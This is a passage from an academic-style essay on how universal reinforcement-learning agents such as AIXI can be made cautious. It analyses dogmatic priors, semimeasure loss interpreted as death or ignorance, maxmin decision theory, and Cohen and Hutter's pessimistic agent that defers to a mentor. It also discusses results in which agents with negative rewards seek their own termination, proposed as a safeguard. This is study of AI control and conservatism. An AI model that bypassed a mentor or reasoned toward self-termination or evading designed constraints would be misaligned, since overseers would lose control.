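A designer could try to include such harms in the reward, but the reward would have to be very accurate. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that the results can be very bad even if the agent's reward only rarely differs from what its designers want. They discuss a common countermeasure, KL regularisation, which penalises the agent for acting differently from a trusted policy. They state that developers train all leading language models this way, using a policy that merely predicts text as the trusted one.

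Like a dogmatic prior, this penalty keeps the agent close to a trusted policy. But the penalty is part of what the agent maximises, not a belief about the world, so a surprising reward cannot refute it. It still offers only as much safety as the trusted policy does, and Cohen and colleagues report that the method has problems when that policy is a Bayesian predictor.

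## Whether fear of some actions rather than others is arbitrary

A designer can use a dogmatic prior to keep a robot on the road or, just as easily, on the ledge. The construction works the same way for both routes, so any reason for calling the first robot cautious and the second reckless must come from outside it.

The definition of a universal prior supplies no such reason. Leike and Hutter rely on a short lemma about mixing. Take a universal mixture $\xi$ whose weights a program can approximate from below, any environment $\rho$ in the class, and rational numbers $q > 0$ and $q' \ge 0$ with a sum of at most 1. Then

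$$q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is again a universal mixture. The lemma sets no condition on which actions $\rho$ punishes.

For every computable policy $\pi$, there is another computable policy $\bar\pi$ with a different first action. The dogmatic prior for $\pi$ therefore has a counterpart for $\bar\pi$, which makes the agent nearly certain that $\pi$'s first action leads to hell. Both priors are universal, so according to the symmetry objection, the agent's fear depends on which prior the designer picked and is no evidence about the dangers of leaving $\pi$.

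Giving the agent both fears at once doesn't help. Suppose a robot assigns 49.5% probability to hell for leaving the road, 49.5% to hell for leaving the ledge, and 1% to the original mixture. As before, it underestimates the risk of falling, and ignoring both hells, it values the ledge at 0.594 and the road at 0.58. At the first step the road is worth $0.505 \times 0.58 \approx 0.293$ and the ledge $0.505 \times 0.594 \approx 0.300$. The fears reduce both values by the same factor, so the robot takes the ledge, as it would with an ordinary prior. Its first reward there refutes the hell for leaving the road. The other hell then has weight $0.495/0.505$, or about 98%, so from the second step on the robot is dogmatic about the ledge. If it had estimated the risk correctly, it would have started on the road and become dogmatic about that.

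### Pascal's wager and the other gods

Pascal's wager raises a similar problem. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that one should live as a believer, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly loss. Critics reply with the many-gods objection, which is that some other god might reward unbelievers and punish Pascal's believers. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue just as Pascal did.

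If both gods offer infinite rewards, belief and unbelief both have infinite expected value, even if one god is more probable than the other. AIXI does not have this problem, because no value exceeds 1. For the robot with two fears, a small imbalance settles the choice. It starts on the road if the hell for leaving the road has more than about 50.1% of the weight, which leaves 48.9% for the other hell. So even a weak reason to think one hell more likely than the other would decide what the robot does, but so would an accident of how someone wrote the prior.

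Defenders of the wager often reply that a god invented by a philosopher for the sake of argument deserves less credence than one with a long tradition of testimony. Whether or not this succeeds in theology, it is the right kind of reply, because it offers evidence for one threat that the other lacks. The hell in a dogmatic prior has no such evidence and, like the philosopher's god, exists only because someone described it.

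"Dogmatic" also has a different meaning in discussions of Pascal's wager and of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens an astronomical amount of harm unless the victim hands over a wallet. There, a dogmatic prior dismisses such threats by assigning proportionally lower probabilities to larger supposed effects of an action. If a threat to harm $N$ people gets a probability of at most $1/N$, the expected number of people harmed is at most one, however large a number the mugger names.

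That prior has nearly the opposite effect from Leike and Hutter's. It protects people from tiny probabilities of unlimited losses, while theirs makes an agent obey an almost certain threat of a limited loss. Both have the weakness that someone chose the belief for its effect on conduct. Defenders of the first prior answer that Ockham's razor also rests on an assumption we make because we could not learn without it. But the razor is a general preference for simple worlds, and "hell if you leave the road" is about as simple as "hell if you leave the ledge", so it gives little reason to fear one more than the other.

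### A principle that rules out every option

In public policy, the precautionary principle is roughly the idea that regulators should restrict an activity that may cause serious harm even before scientists have established the danger. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of this principle give no guidance because they rule out every option, including inaction. A regulator who delays a new drug protects some patients from side effects and leaves others without a treatment that might have saved them. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

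A dogmatic prior guides the robot in the same way. Its guidance is firm because the designer included one hell in the prior and left out the mirror-image hell.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of criticism in a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, by limiting the principle to cases that meet several conditions, one of which is that the feared outcomes are realistic. A regulator then has to guard against credible harms but not merely conceivable ones. Under this condition, the robot would disregard both hells but still guard against falling from the ledge.

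Daniel Steel's 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* adds a requirement of consistency. In his account, applying the principle means settling how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution to take. The standard that justifies a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. If robots have fallen on the ledge but not on the road, "avoid any route on which robots have fallen" meets this requirement, since it leaves the road open. "Avoid any route that leads to hell in some describable world" does not, because it excludes the road as well. The hell in a dogmatic prior meets only this second rule's standard of evidence.

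Steel and Gardiner show how a principle of caution can avoid forbidding everything, but both do so by requiring evidence. A universal prior is set before any evidence arrives, so any preference between the two hells at that stage must come from the prior's weights.

### Program lengths

A natural reference machine might create that preference by making one hell much easier to describe than the other. Leike and Hutter tried to measure how unnatural each of their bad machines is, using the length of the programs that translate between it and an ordinary machine $U$. Leike later added a third machine. The table gives upper bounds on these lengths in bits.

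| Prior | Running the bad machine on $U$ | Running $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ |
| Gödel prior | $K(U) + K(\mathrm{PA}) + O(1)$ | 0 |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, $K(\pi)$ is the corresponding length for the policy, and $O(1)$ stands for a fixed constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, returning from the dogmatic machine to the ordinary one takes only 7 bits. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it takes 10, so three more bits raise the weight on hell from 99% to 99.9%. (These figures fit the weights in Leike's thesis. The mixture in the 2015 paper gives $\xi$ the weight $\varepsilon/2$, which requires one more bit.)

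Specifying the dogmatic machine takes about as many bits as the program for $\pi$, so requiring short translations can exclude a complicated dogma. But this requirement can't be used to choose between a dogma and its opposite. If there are two actions, the program for "always take the other action" is the program for $\pi$ plus an instruction to swap its output. The two lengths differ by at most a constant, so the table has nearly the same entries for a prior that makes the agent fear the ledge as for one that makes it fear the road.

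The third row shows that a machine can be harmful even when the translation back to the ordinary machine takes no bits. The Gödel prior concerns AIXI*tl*, a computable approximation to AIXI that uses only policies whose claimed values it can verify by a formal proof. The altered machine includes a search for a contradiction in PA (Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers). If these axioms are consistent, the search never ends and the machine computes exactly what the ordinary one does. But one cannot prove within PA that the search never ends, so AIXI*tl* cannot verify any policy and is useless.

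### Müller's search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find weights for the machines themselves. He started with a string $s$ of a million random bits. A simple machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, has no short program for $s$ and gives it a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1 it passes the rest to $U_{\text{nice}}$. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability of at least one half.

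His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. $U_{\text{bad}}$ turns into $U_{\text{nice}}$ after a single 1, while $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs all of $s$ before it can behave like $U_{\text{bad}}$. If we feed a machine random bits and note which machine it imitates after each one, we get a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, those frequencies would be natural weights that don't depend on the starting machine. With only these two machines, a chance of about 1/2 of moving from $U_{\text{bad}}$ to $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a chance of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of moving back, $U_{\text{bad}}$ would have a weight of about $2^{-999{,}999}$.

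Among all universal machines, however, no stable frequencies exist. Müller constructed an endless series of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If all of them are 0, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. Each one is universal, because a run of zeros leads back to an ordinary machine. But the chance of such a run shrinks so fast that a walk that starts at $M_1$ stays in the series forever with probability

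$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29 .$$

The walk can therefore drift away and never return, and the long-run frequency of each machine is zero. Müller compared the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller also found smaller sets of machines for which the frequencies do settle. But someone has to choose the set, and he proved that the choice is never unique. Applying any computable renaming of the output strings to every machine in the set produces a new set that also has stable frequencies, and each renamed machine keeps the weight of its original. In Müller's example, a physicist can write down the state of a box of gas with positions before velocities or the other way round, and nothing in the mathematics of computation makes either order the natural one. He concluded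 that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of this ambiguity.

The conclusion is an argument rather than a theorem about all possible methods, but it closely fits the symmetry objection. Engineers who label a robot's road action 0 and its ledge action 1 could as easily have swapped the labels. If a prior makes the robot fear action 1 only because of its label, the swap turns a fear of the ledge into a fear of the road. If the fear is based on records of falls, the robot still fears the ledge, because the labels in the records must be swapped too.

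### Later proposals

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The reference machine would then be set by physics instead of chosen from among abstract machines. But this would not obviously favour one hell over the other, because a device that punishes leaving the road need not be bigger than one that punishes leaving the ledge.

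A requirement of symmetry looks more promising. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, offered it as an answer to the 2015 paper's question about what makes a machine desirable. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and paired every environment with one in which all rewards have the opposite sign. A symmetric machine needs equally long programs for both, so an environment that punishes some departure forever has no more weight than one that rewards it forever.

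Dogmatic machines can easily meet the symmetry requirement. Alexander and Hutter make any machine symmetric by adding a bit to the start of each program that tells the machine whether to reverse the rewards. This works on a dogmatic machine too, and the threatening world and its reward-reversed twin offset each other only briefly. Suppose that in the threatening world a correct guess earns 1 and leaving the policy brings −1 forever, while the twin reverses both rewards. Once a correct guess earns 1, the agent can rule out the twin, but the threat remains. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still treats symmetry as a candidate desirable property, but concedes that such properties are "elusive".

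One could also average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studied such averages for sequence prediction. He proved that averages giving every universal machine a positive weight produce exactly the same class of priors as single universal machines. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. Young calls this a partial answer to the search for natural machines, because it implies that a class of priors with special merits cannot allow arbitrary weights on the universal machines.

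His method also updates the machines' weights on a body of data. But if no sequence in the data contains a departure from $\pi$, machines that disagree only about departures predict the data equally well and keep their relative weights, so the update does not help choose among them.

Predictions from different machines at least converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) warns that anyone who gives up this convergence is left with subjectivity and dependence on a language. An agent that never leaves $\pi$ has the same problem when it predicts the results of any other policy.

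### Reasons that could break the symmetry

If weights alone cannot justify the fear, something about the agent's situation might, such as its having followed $\pi$ so far without disaster. Suppose a robot on the road starts with 50% on ordinary worlds and 50% on worlds in which the road leads to hell at some step $n$, with a share of $\frac{1}{n(n+1)}$ of that half for each $n$. Each uneventful step rules out one of these hells. After 999 such steps, the remaining hells have about 0.1% of the weight. The rate depends on the prior, but the total weight of the later hells must fall towards zero under any prior, because the weights have a finite sum.

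Meanwhile, the weight on "hell for leaving the road" does not change. Evidence that $\pi$ is safe breaks the symmetry in its favour, but it is not evidence that the alternatives are deadly. It can justify some reluctance to exchange a known route for an unknown one, but hardly a 99% belief in hell. A short record is also weak evidence of safety. A robot on a ledge with a 1% risk per step has a 61% chance of surviving 50 steps, and its clean record would then favour staying there.

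Designers may also know things that the agent does not. Ray Solomonoff thought that a prior should contain such knowledge. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he found an objective machine and dismissed it because it held no prior information. A designer who knows about the ledge could defend a prior that makes the agent fear it, even if that prior looks arbitrary to someone without that knowledge.

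The designer can instead supply the knowledge as data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends placing prior knowledge before the data, as if the predictor had observed it, and notes that the choice of machine then matters much less. Suppose earlier robots together took 10,000 steps on the ledge and fell 100 times. A new robot initially estimates the risk of a fall at 0.1% per step, as firmly as if it had seen one fall in 1,000 steps. After reading the logs, it estimates the risk at $101/11{,}000$, or about 0.92%. The ledge is then worth about 0.549, less than the road's 0.58. The robot stays on the road without believing in hell, and people can check its reason against the logs. This remedy works only if the logs cover the actions in question, as they do here.

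A third possible reason to fear some actions more than others is that some losses are permanent. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and lose less and less by having started late. He proved that in such environments, under some conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, meaning the reward it misses compared with the best policy for that environment grows more slowly than time. In a recoverable environment, a strong fear of exploring does not protect an agent from any permanent loss.

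Where a mistake can be final, waiting may be worth more than either option. Take the bandit whose blue arm either pays 0.9 or jams the machine, with equal probability. Pulling blue now is worth 0.45, and staying on red is worth 0.6. Suppose that an engineer will open the machine after the next step and report what blue does. One more pull of red, followed by the better arm, is worth

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.735 .$$

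Red has an advantage here that its label cannot explain. Pulling it keeps blue available, while a jam would remove both.

An action has the advantage if it keeps the other one available, and that may not be the familiar action. The pilot in the descending aircraft had only a few steps left to pull up, so leaving the controls alone was the irreversible choice. If one button leads permanently to heaven and the other permanently to hell, and the agent cannot tell which is which, permanence gives no reason to prefer either.

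### Four tests of principled caution

These reasons suggest four tests for whether an agent's caution is more than an arbitrary choice of weights.

1. What the agent fears follows from evidence or precedent.
2. The reasons for the fear survive a change of reference machine.
3. Someone has stated a guarantee that determines how strong the fear should be.
4. Evidence can reduce the fear without anyone taking the fatal risk.

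The robot with the fall records passes the first test, but the dogmatic robot does not. Precedents other than disasters can also count. If trusted operators have often driven on the road and never on the ledge, their habit is a fact about the world that gives the robot some reason to treat the routes differently.

For the second test, the logs are about $2^{203}$ times as probable if the risk is 1% per step as they are if it is 0.1%. To outweigh the logs, a new reference machine would have to favour the lower figure by more than 203 bits. The dogmatic machine lengthens the programs of ordinary worlds by only 7 bits, which is enough to determine the robot's behaviour. No reason can survive every change of machine, since some machine will give nearly all its weight to a new hell that starts on the road tomorrow, which the logs can't rule out. But that hell fails the first test, because nobody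 has any evidence for it.

For the third test, suppose the operator wants the chance of losing the robot within 100 steps on the ledge to be at most 1%. The risk per step must then be at most about 0.01%, and to be 95% confident of that, the operator would need about 30,000 test steps without a fall. A stricter limit requires a longer test, and relaxing the limit gives the robot a reason to be less afraid. One could also guarantee that the agent will probably not cause an unprecedented kind of disaster. The $\varepsilon$ in a dogmatic prior also comes with a guarantee, but only of obedience, and nobody derives $\varepsilon$ from how dangerous the alternatives are.

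The operator can use cheap, expendable machines to carry out those 30,000 steps. The robot with the logs could pass the fourth test by watching them from the road and lowering its estimate of the risk. The dogmatic robot could watch the same machines and learn that they cross safely, but after 30,000 safe crossings, it would still be 99% sure that its own first step off the road leads to hell.

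## Ignorance as a ground for assuming the worst

The dogmatic robot feared leaving the road because its designer wrote that fear into the prior. Caution could also come from what an agent cannot predict. If the probabilities it assigns to an action's outcomes sum to less than one, the agent can treat the missing probability as the chance of a bad outcome. The designer then doesn't have to specify which actions to avoid. Some probability is always missing in a universal mixture, because some of its hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history.

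### Predictions that run out

Imagine a program that prints ten observations and rewards, then searches for an odd perfect number before it prints the eleventh. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) Nobody knows whether an odd one exists, so nobody knows whether the program will ever print anything more. No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop in this way, so a universal mixture has to include them. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation and reward can add up to less than 1. A function with this property is a semimeasure, and the shortfall after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is the semimeasure loss:

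$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{o,r} \nu(o, r \mid h, a) .$$

Suppose hypotheses with 80% of the weight predict a reward of 0.6 after action $b$, and the other 20% predict nothing. The mixture then gives the reward of 0.6 a probability of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 of the probability is missing. An agent that compares $b$ with another action has to assign a value to that missing probability.

### The missing probability as a chance of death

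*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. A policy gives an action only after a history that ends in an observation and a reward, so if these never arrive, the agent can never act again. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent treats this ending exactly like hell (Theorem 5), even if none of the agent's hypotheses describes a hell.

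Suppose an agent cares only about the next reward. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.5 for certain, and action $b$ is the one with the missing 0.2 of probability. If death counts as 0, $b$ is worth $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so the agent chooses $a$.

Now subtract 1 from every reward. With ordinary probabilities, this would lower the value of every action by 1 and change no decision. But death brings no reward to subtract from, so it stays at 0. Action $a$ is now worth −0.5, while $b$ is worth

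$$0.8 \times (-0.4) + 0.2 \times 0 = -0.32 .$$

The agent switches to $b$, whose most attractive feature is now the chance of dying. A much smaller shift is enough to cause this. Subtracting 0.1 makes the two actions equal, and subtracting any more makes $b$ better, even while both known rewards are still positive.

Martin and colleagues proved the extreme version for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0, the agent avoids every action that leads to certain death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available (Theorem 8). They suggested that designers might use this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, but conceded that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

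The death reading also makes caution fade for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot on a ledge gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, each step carries a 1% chance of death. The other has no risk of death but otherwise makes the same predictions. Each step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.99, so its weight falls to 27% after 100 steps and 0.65% after 500. By then, the robot's estimate of its risk per step has fallen from 0.5% to 0.0065%, even if the true risk is 1%. At that true risk, fewer than one robot in a hundred survives 500 steps, but no robot lives to observe the death that would count against the safe hypothesis. Martin and colleagues showed that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes goes to zero if it keeps surviving (Theorems 9 and 11).

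The agent's estimate need not change for actions it never takes. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal, so it can come to believe that it will live forever without believing that it is immortal. The dogmatic agent's belief in hell persists for the same reason.

### The missing probability as ignorance

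A program may stop because of a search for an odd perfect number, which has nothing to do with the robot's safety. A hypothesis can also describe the robot's destruction without stopping, for example by predicting black camera images forever. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) wrote that they knew of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and proposed interpreting the loss as total ignorance instead. On this reading, the mixture assigns 0.8 of the probability after $b$ to a reward of 0.6 and leaves open how the other 0.2 is divided among the possible outcomes.

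On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, that contains every way of assigning the missing probability. For action $b$, one distribution assigns the missing 0.2 to a reward of 1, another assigns it to a reward of 0, and others divide it among rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter then assigned a value to each policy with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that also works when probabilities do not add up to 1. For rewards that are never negative, the integral is the area under a curve that gives, for each reward level, the probability the semimeasure definitely assigns to getting at least that much. For action $b$, this probability is 0.8 at every level above 0 and up to 0.6, so the area is again 0.48. If the probabilities add up to 1, the integral is the ordinary expected value. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected value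 in the credal set, so the missing 0.2 is counted as the worst outcome that could fill it.

This value survives the shift of the reward scale. After we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst possible reward is −1, and $b$ is worth

$$0.8 \times (-0.4) + 0.2 \times (-1) = -0.52 ,$$

which is still 0.02 below $a$. A third option, due to Solomonoff, ignores the hypotheses that predict nothing and rescales the rest to a total of 1.

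| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of $b$ ($a$ is worth 0.5) | Value of $b$ after subtracting 1 ($a$ is worth −0.5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, always worth 0 | 0.48 | −0.32 | First $a$, then $b$ |
| Worst possible reward | 0.48 | −0.52 | $a$ both times |
| Ignored, with the rest rescaled | 0.60 | −0.40 | $b$ both times |

In the first column of values, death and the worst case give the same result because the lowest possible reward is 0. Wyeth and Hutter proved more generally that if there are finitely many possible rewards and the lowest is 0, the Choquet value of a policy equals the standard value that AIXI maximises (Theorem 11). Anyone who regards the loss as ignorance can therefore describe standard AIXI as an agent that assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open.

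One of their examples shows how much depends on the lowest reward. An agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that the history ends first. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if an ended history brings nothing more. But no reward in this world is below 1, so the worst way to continue the history is a reward of 1 at every step. The Choquet value of always taking action 2 is therefore

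$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left(1 + 2^{-t}\right) = \tfrac43 .$$

An agent that interprets the loss as death prefers action 1. If it instead interprets the loss as ignorance, it prefers action 2 no matter how pessimistic it is, because even the worst case under action 2 is as good as action 1.

The ignorance reading has the mathematical advantage that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below. This is not generally possible for the standard value when rewards can be negative. But the advantage doesn't explain why an ignorant agent should expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter concede that their reading "does not inherently justify pessimism" and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be preferable. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth describes the result as one line of evidence that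 such pessimism may be natural, and says its implications need further study.

### Bets on an unknown urn

Economists have argued for decades about whether it is rational to assume the worst under ignorance. The debate began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A bettor picks an urn and a colour, and wins \$100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this, because if that probability is below one half, the probability of drawing red is above one half.

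*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989) explains the preference with a set of priors. The person considers several probabilities possible, calculates each bet's expected utility under every one, and judges the bet by the lowest result. She then chooses the bet whose lowest result is highest, a rule called maxmin expected utility. If she thinks that between 30% and 70% of the balls in urn B are black, and utility is proportional to money, each bet on urn B is worth \$30 to her and each bet on urn A is worth \$50.

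Their theorem derives this rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Besides standard conditions, such as transitivity, it uses two less familiar ones:

- If someone ranks one bet above another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same known lottery doesn't change the ranking.
- If she likes two bets equally, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second condition, uncertainty aversion, reflects the value of hedging. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so this mixed bet is worth \$50, although a bet on either colour alone is worth only \$30. Preferences meet all the conditions exactly when they follow the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors.

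The theorem determines the utility function except for its zero point and unit. Subtracting 1 from every utility therefore cannot change what a maxmin agent chooses, which is why the worst-case row of the table is stable. The set of priors comes from the person's preferences, so the theorem does not determine how wide the set ought to be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) evaluates learning agents' choices by a related kind of lowest expectation.

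### Whether the pessimist is rational

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, defended the rule by criticizing the Bayesian alternative. They imagined a lecture on "Cydophines and Abordites", two words the listener has never heard, and asked for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. A Bayesian has to name a number, but they thought it irrational to pick one arbitrarily and then act as if it were knowledge. They also described a health official who must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. She could stay with a default, such as common medical practice, or compare the worst cases.

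Choosing between options by comparing their worst cases violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived Bayesian decision-making in 1954. Under this principle, a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Gilboa and colleagues did not claim that comparing worst cases is perfectly rational. They concluded that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice, because a person can't satisfy every axiom and also have evidence for every belief.

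Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, considered that drawback too serious. They argued that people who treat Ellsberg's preferences as rational must also accept decisions that depend on money already spent or that avoid free information. An urn from their paper, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion, can illustrate the second problem. Each winning bet pays 10. A pessimist prefers betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". She values the first bet at 6.67, because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3, and the second at 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls.

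Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she bets, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she updates every prior in her set, finds that black has a chance of at least 1/3 while red may have no chance, and bets on black. Accepting the offer is therefore equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", which is worth only 3.33 to her in advance, so she would rather not be told.

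Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. That may excuse the person at the urn, who has to give up something whichever rule she adopts, but the same behavior would be worrying in a robot that could check a ledge before stepping onto it.

AIXI itself avoids the problem. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the Choquet value is also an ordinary expected value, taken over both complete histories and histories that break off, where each history that breaks off is valued at its worst continuation. An agent that maximises an ordinary expected value cannot lose by receiving free information. But the agent also acts exactly like a Bayesian whose prior gives the missing 20% to the worst outcome. The ignorance reading offers a new reason for assigning the 20% this way, but it doesn't change the agent's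 behaviour.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explained why pessimism feels sensible. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet on an unknown urn may have filled it to make the other side lose. Assuming the worst is a good response to such an opponent, and people may carry the habit over to laboratory urns that nobody has rigged. By this argument, an agent facing an adversary has a reason for pessimism that a robot alone on a mountain lacks. The robot still can't steer events it can't predict, so they will probably turn out worse for it than the outcomes it can arrange. This weaker reason supports some discount on the unknown, but not assigning it the lowest possible value.

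### Pessimism and the four tests

Pessimism about missing probability is not principled caution as defined earlier, because it does not follow from evidence or precedent. The 0.2 missing after action $b$ comes from programs that stop, not from any record of harm. Lack of evidence is not evidence of harm, though it is a good reason not to state a precise probability of harm.

This caution also depends on the reference machine. Suppose the environment behind the dogmatic prior produces no output after a departure from $\pi$, instead of reward 0. With the same weights as before and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at least 99% of the probability is then missing after any departure. If the lowest reward is 0, the agent counts the missing part as 0 under both readings and follows $\pi$ as stubbornly as before. A choice of weights can therefore single out forbidden actions even though the rule itself does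 not. Solomonoff's rescaling would prevent this, because it ignores hypotheses that predict nothing, but it would not affect a hypothesis that explicitly predicts hell.

Evidence should also be able to reduce the fear without anyone taking the fatal risk, but the robot on the ledge became less afraid by taking that risk and surviving. Watching expendable machines cross may not help it, just as it didn't help the dogmatic robot, because a program can predict every one of those crossings and still stop at the robot's own first step.

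Pessimism better meets the demand for a stated guarantee. If the mixture is right about the 0.8, the expected reward of $b$ is at least 0.48, whatever happens in the remaining 0.2. The amount of missing probability determines how cautious the agent is, so nobody has to choose a level of caution separately. But the guarantee does not cover mistakes in the probability that the mixture does assign. If no probability is missing, the robot that underestimates the risk of falling still takes the ledge.

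To guard against such mistakes, the agent would have to be pessimistic about its hypotheses as well as about the gaps in them. It cannot consider the worst case over all its hypotheses, because hell is a computable environment and every policy would therefore have a worst-case value of 0. It needs a smaller set, such as the environments it considers most probable.

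## An agent that plans for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that judges every plan by its worst value among the environments it finds most probable. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

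### Ranking the environments

Before each action, the agent ranks its environments by their current weights. It starts at the top of the list and adds environments to a set until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total weight. Then it picks the policy whose lowest value in this set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, is highest:

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) .$$

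The designer chooses $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ lets in less probable environments and makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose the robot on the mountain considers three environments. Staying on the road is worth 0.58 in all of them, but the risk of taking the ledge differs. In the first environment, which has weight 90%, the risk of falling is 0.1% per step and the ledge is worth 0.594. In the second, which has weight 9%, the risk is 1% per step and the ledge is worth 0.545. In the third, which has weight 1%, the robot falls on its first step, so the ledge is worth 0. An agent that averages over all three values the ledge at about 0.584 and takes it. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on $\beta$.

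| $\beta$ | Environments in the set | Worst case on the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Risk of 0.1% | 0.594 | Ledge |
| 95% | Risks of 0.1% and 1% | 0.545 | Road |
| 99.5% | All three | 0 | Road |

This is the maxmin rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived for people betting on urns with unknown contents, except that the set contains environments instead of priors. $\beta$ and the evidence determine the size of the set, which in their theorem depends on each person's preferences.

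### When the agent asks

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it depends on the mentor to show it better ways of acting. The agent keeps a second set of weights over the policies the mentor might be following, and updates them only when the mentor chooses the action. At each step it randomly draws one environment and one mentor policy, according to their weights, and calculates the policy's value in that environment. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

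The random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent's own plan is worth 0.58 in the worst case and the mentor's policy is worth 0.90 under the draw, the agent asks with probability 16%. If the mentor's policy is worth 0.58 or less under the draw, the agent does not ask.

The agent also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0. To keep this from happening forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards never fall below some small positive number, even though the agent thinks a reward of 0 is possible.

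This second rule changes the outcome for the robot that feared hell equally for leaving the road and for leaving the ledge, and took the ledge because the fears cancelled. If both hells are in a pessimistic robot's set, each route is worth 0 in the worst case, so the robot asks its mentor. Suppose the mentor takes the road and the robot gets its usual reward. That rules out the hell for leaving the ledge but not the hell for leaving the road, so the robot stays on the road.

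### Why the agent respects precedent

Suppose nobody has ever driven the robot through the village playground. Call the first drive through it the event $E$. Cohen and Hutter prove that the robot will probably not cause $E$ unless the mentor does so first.

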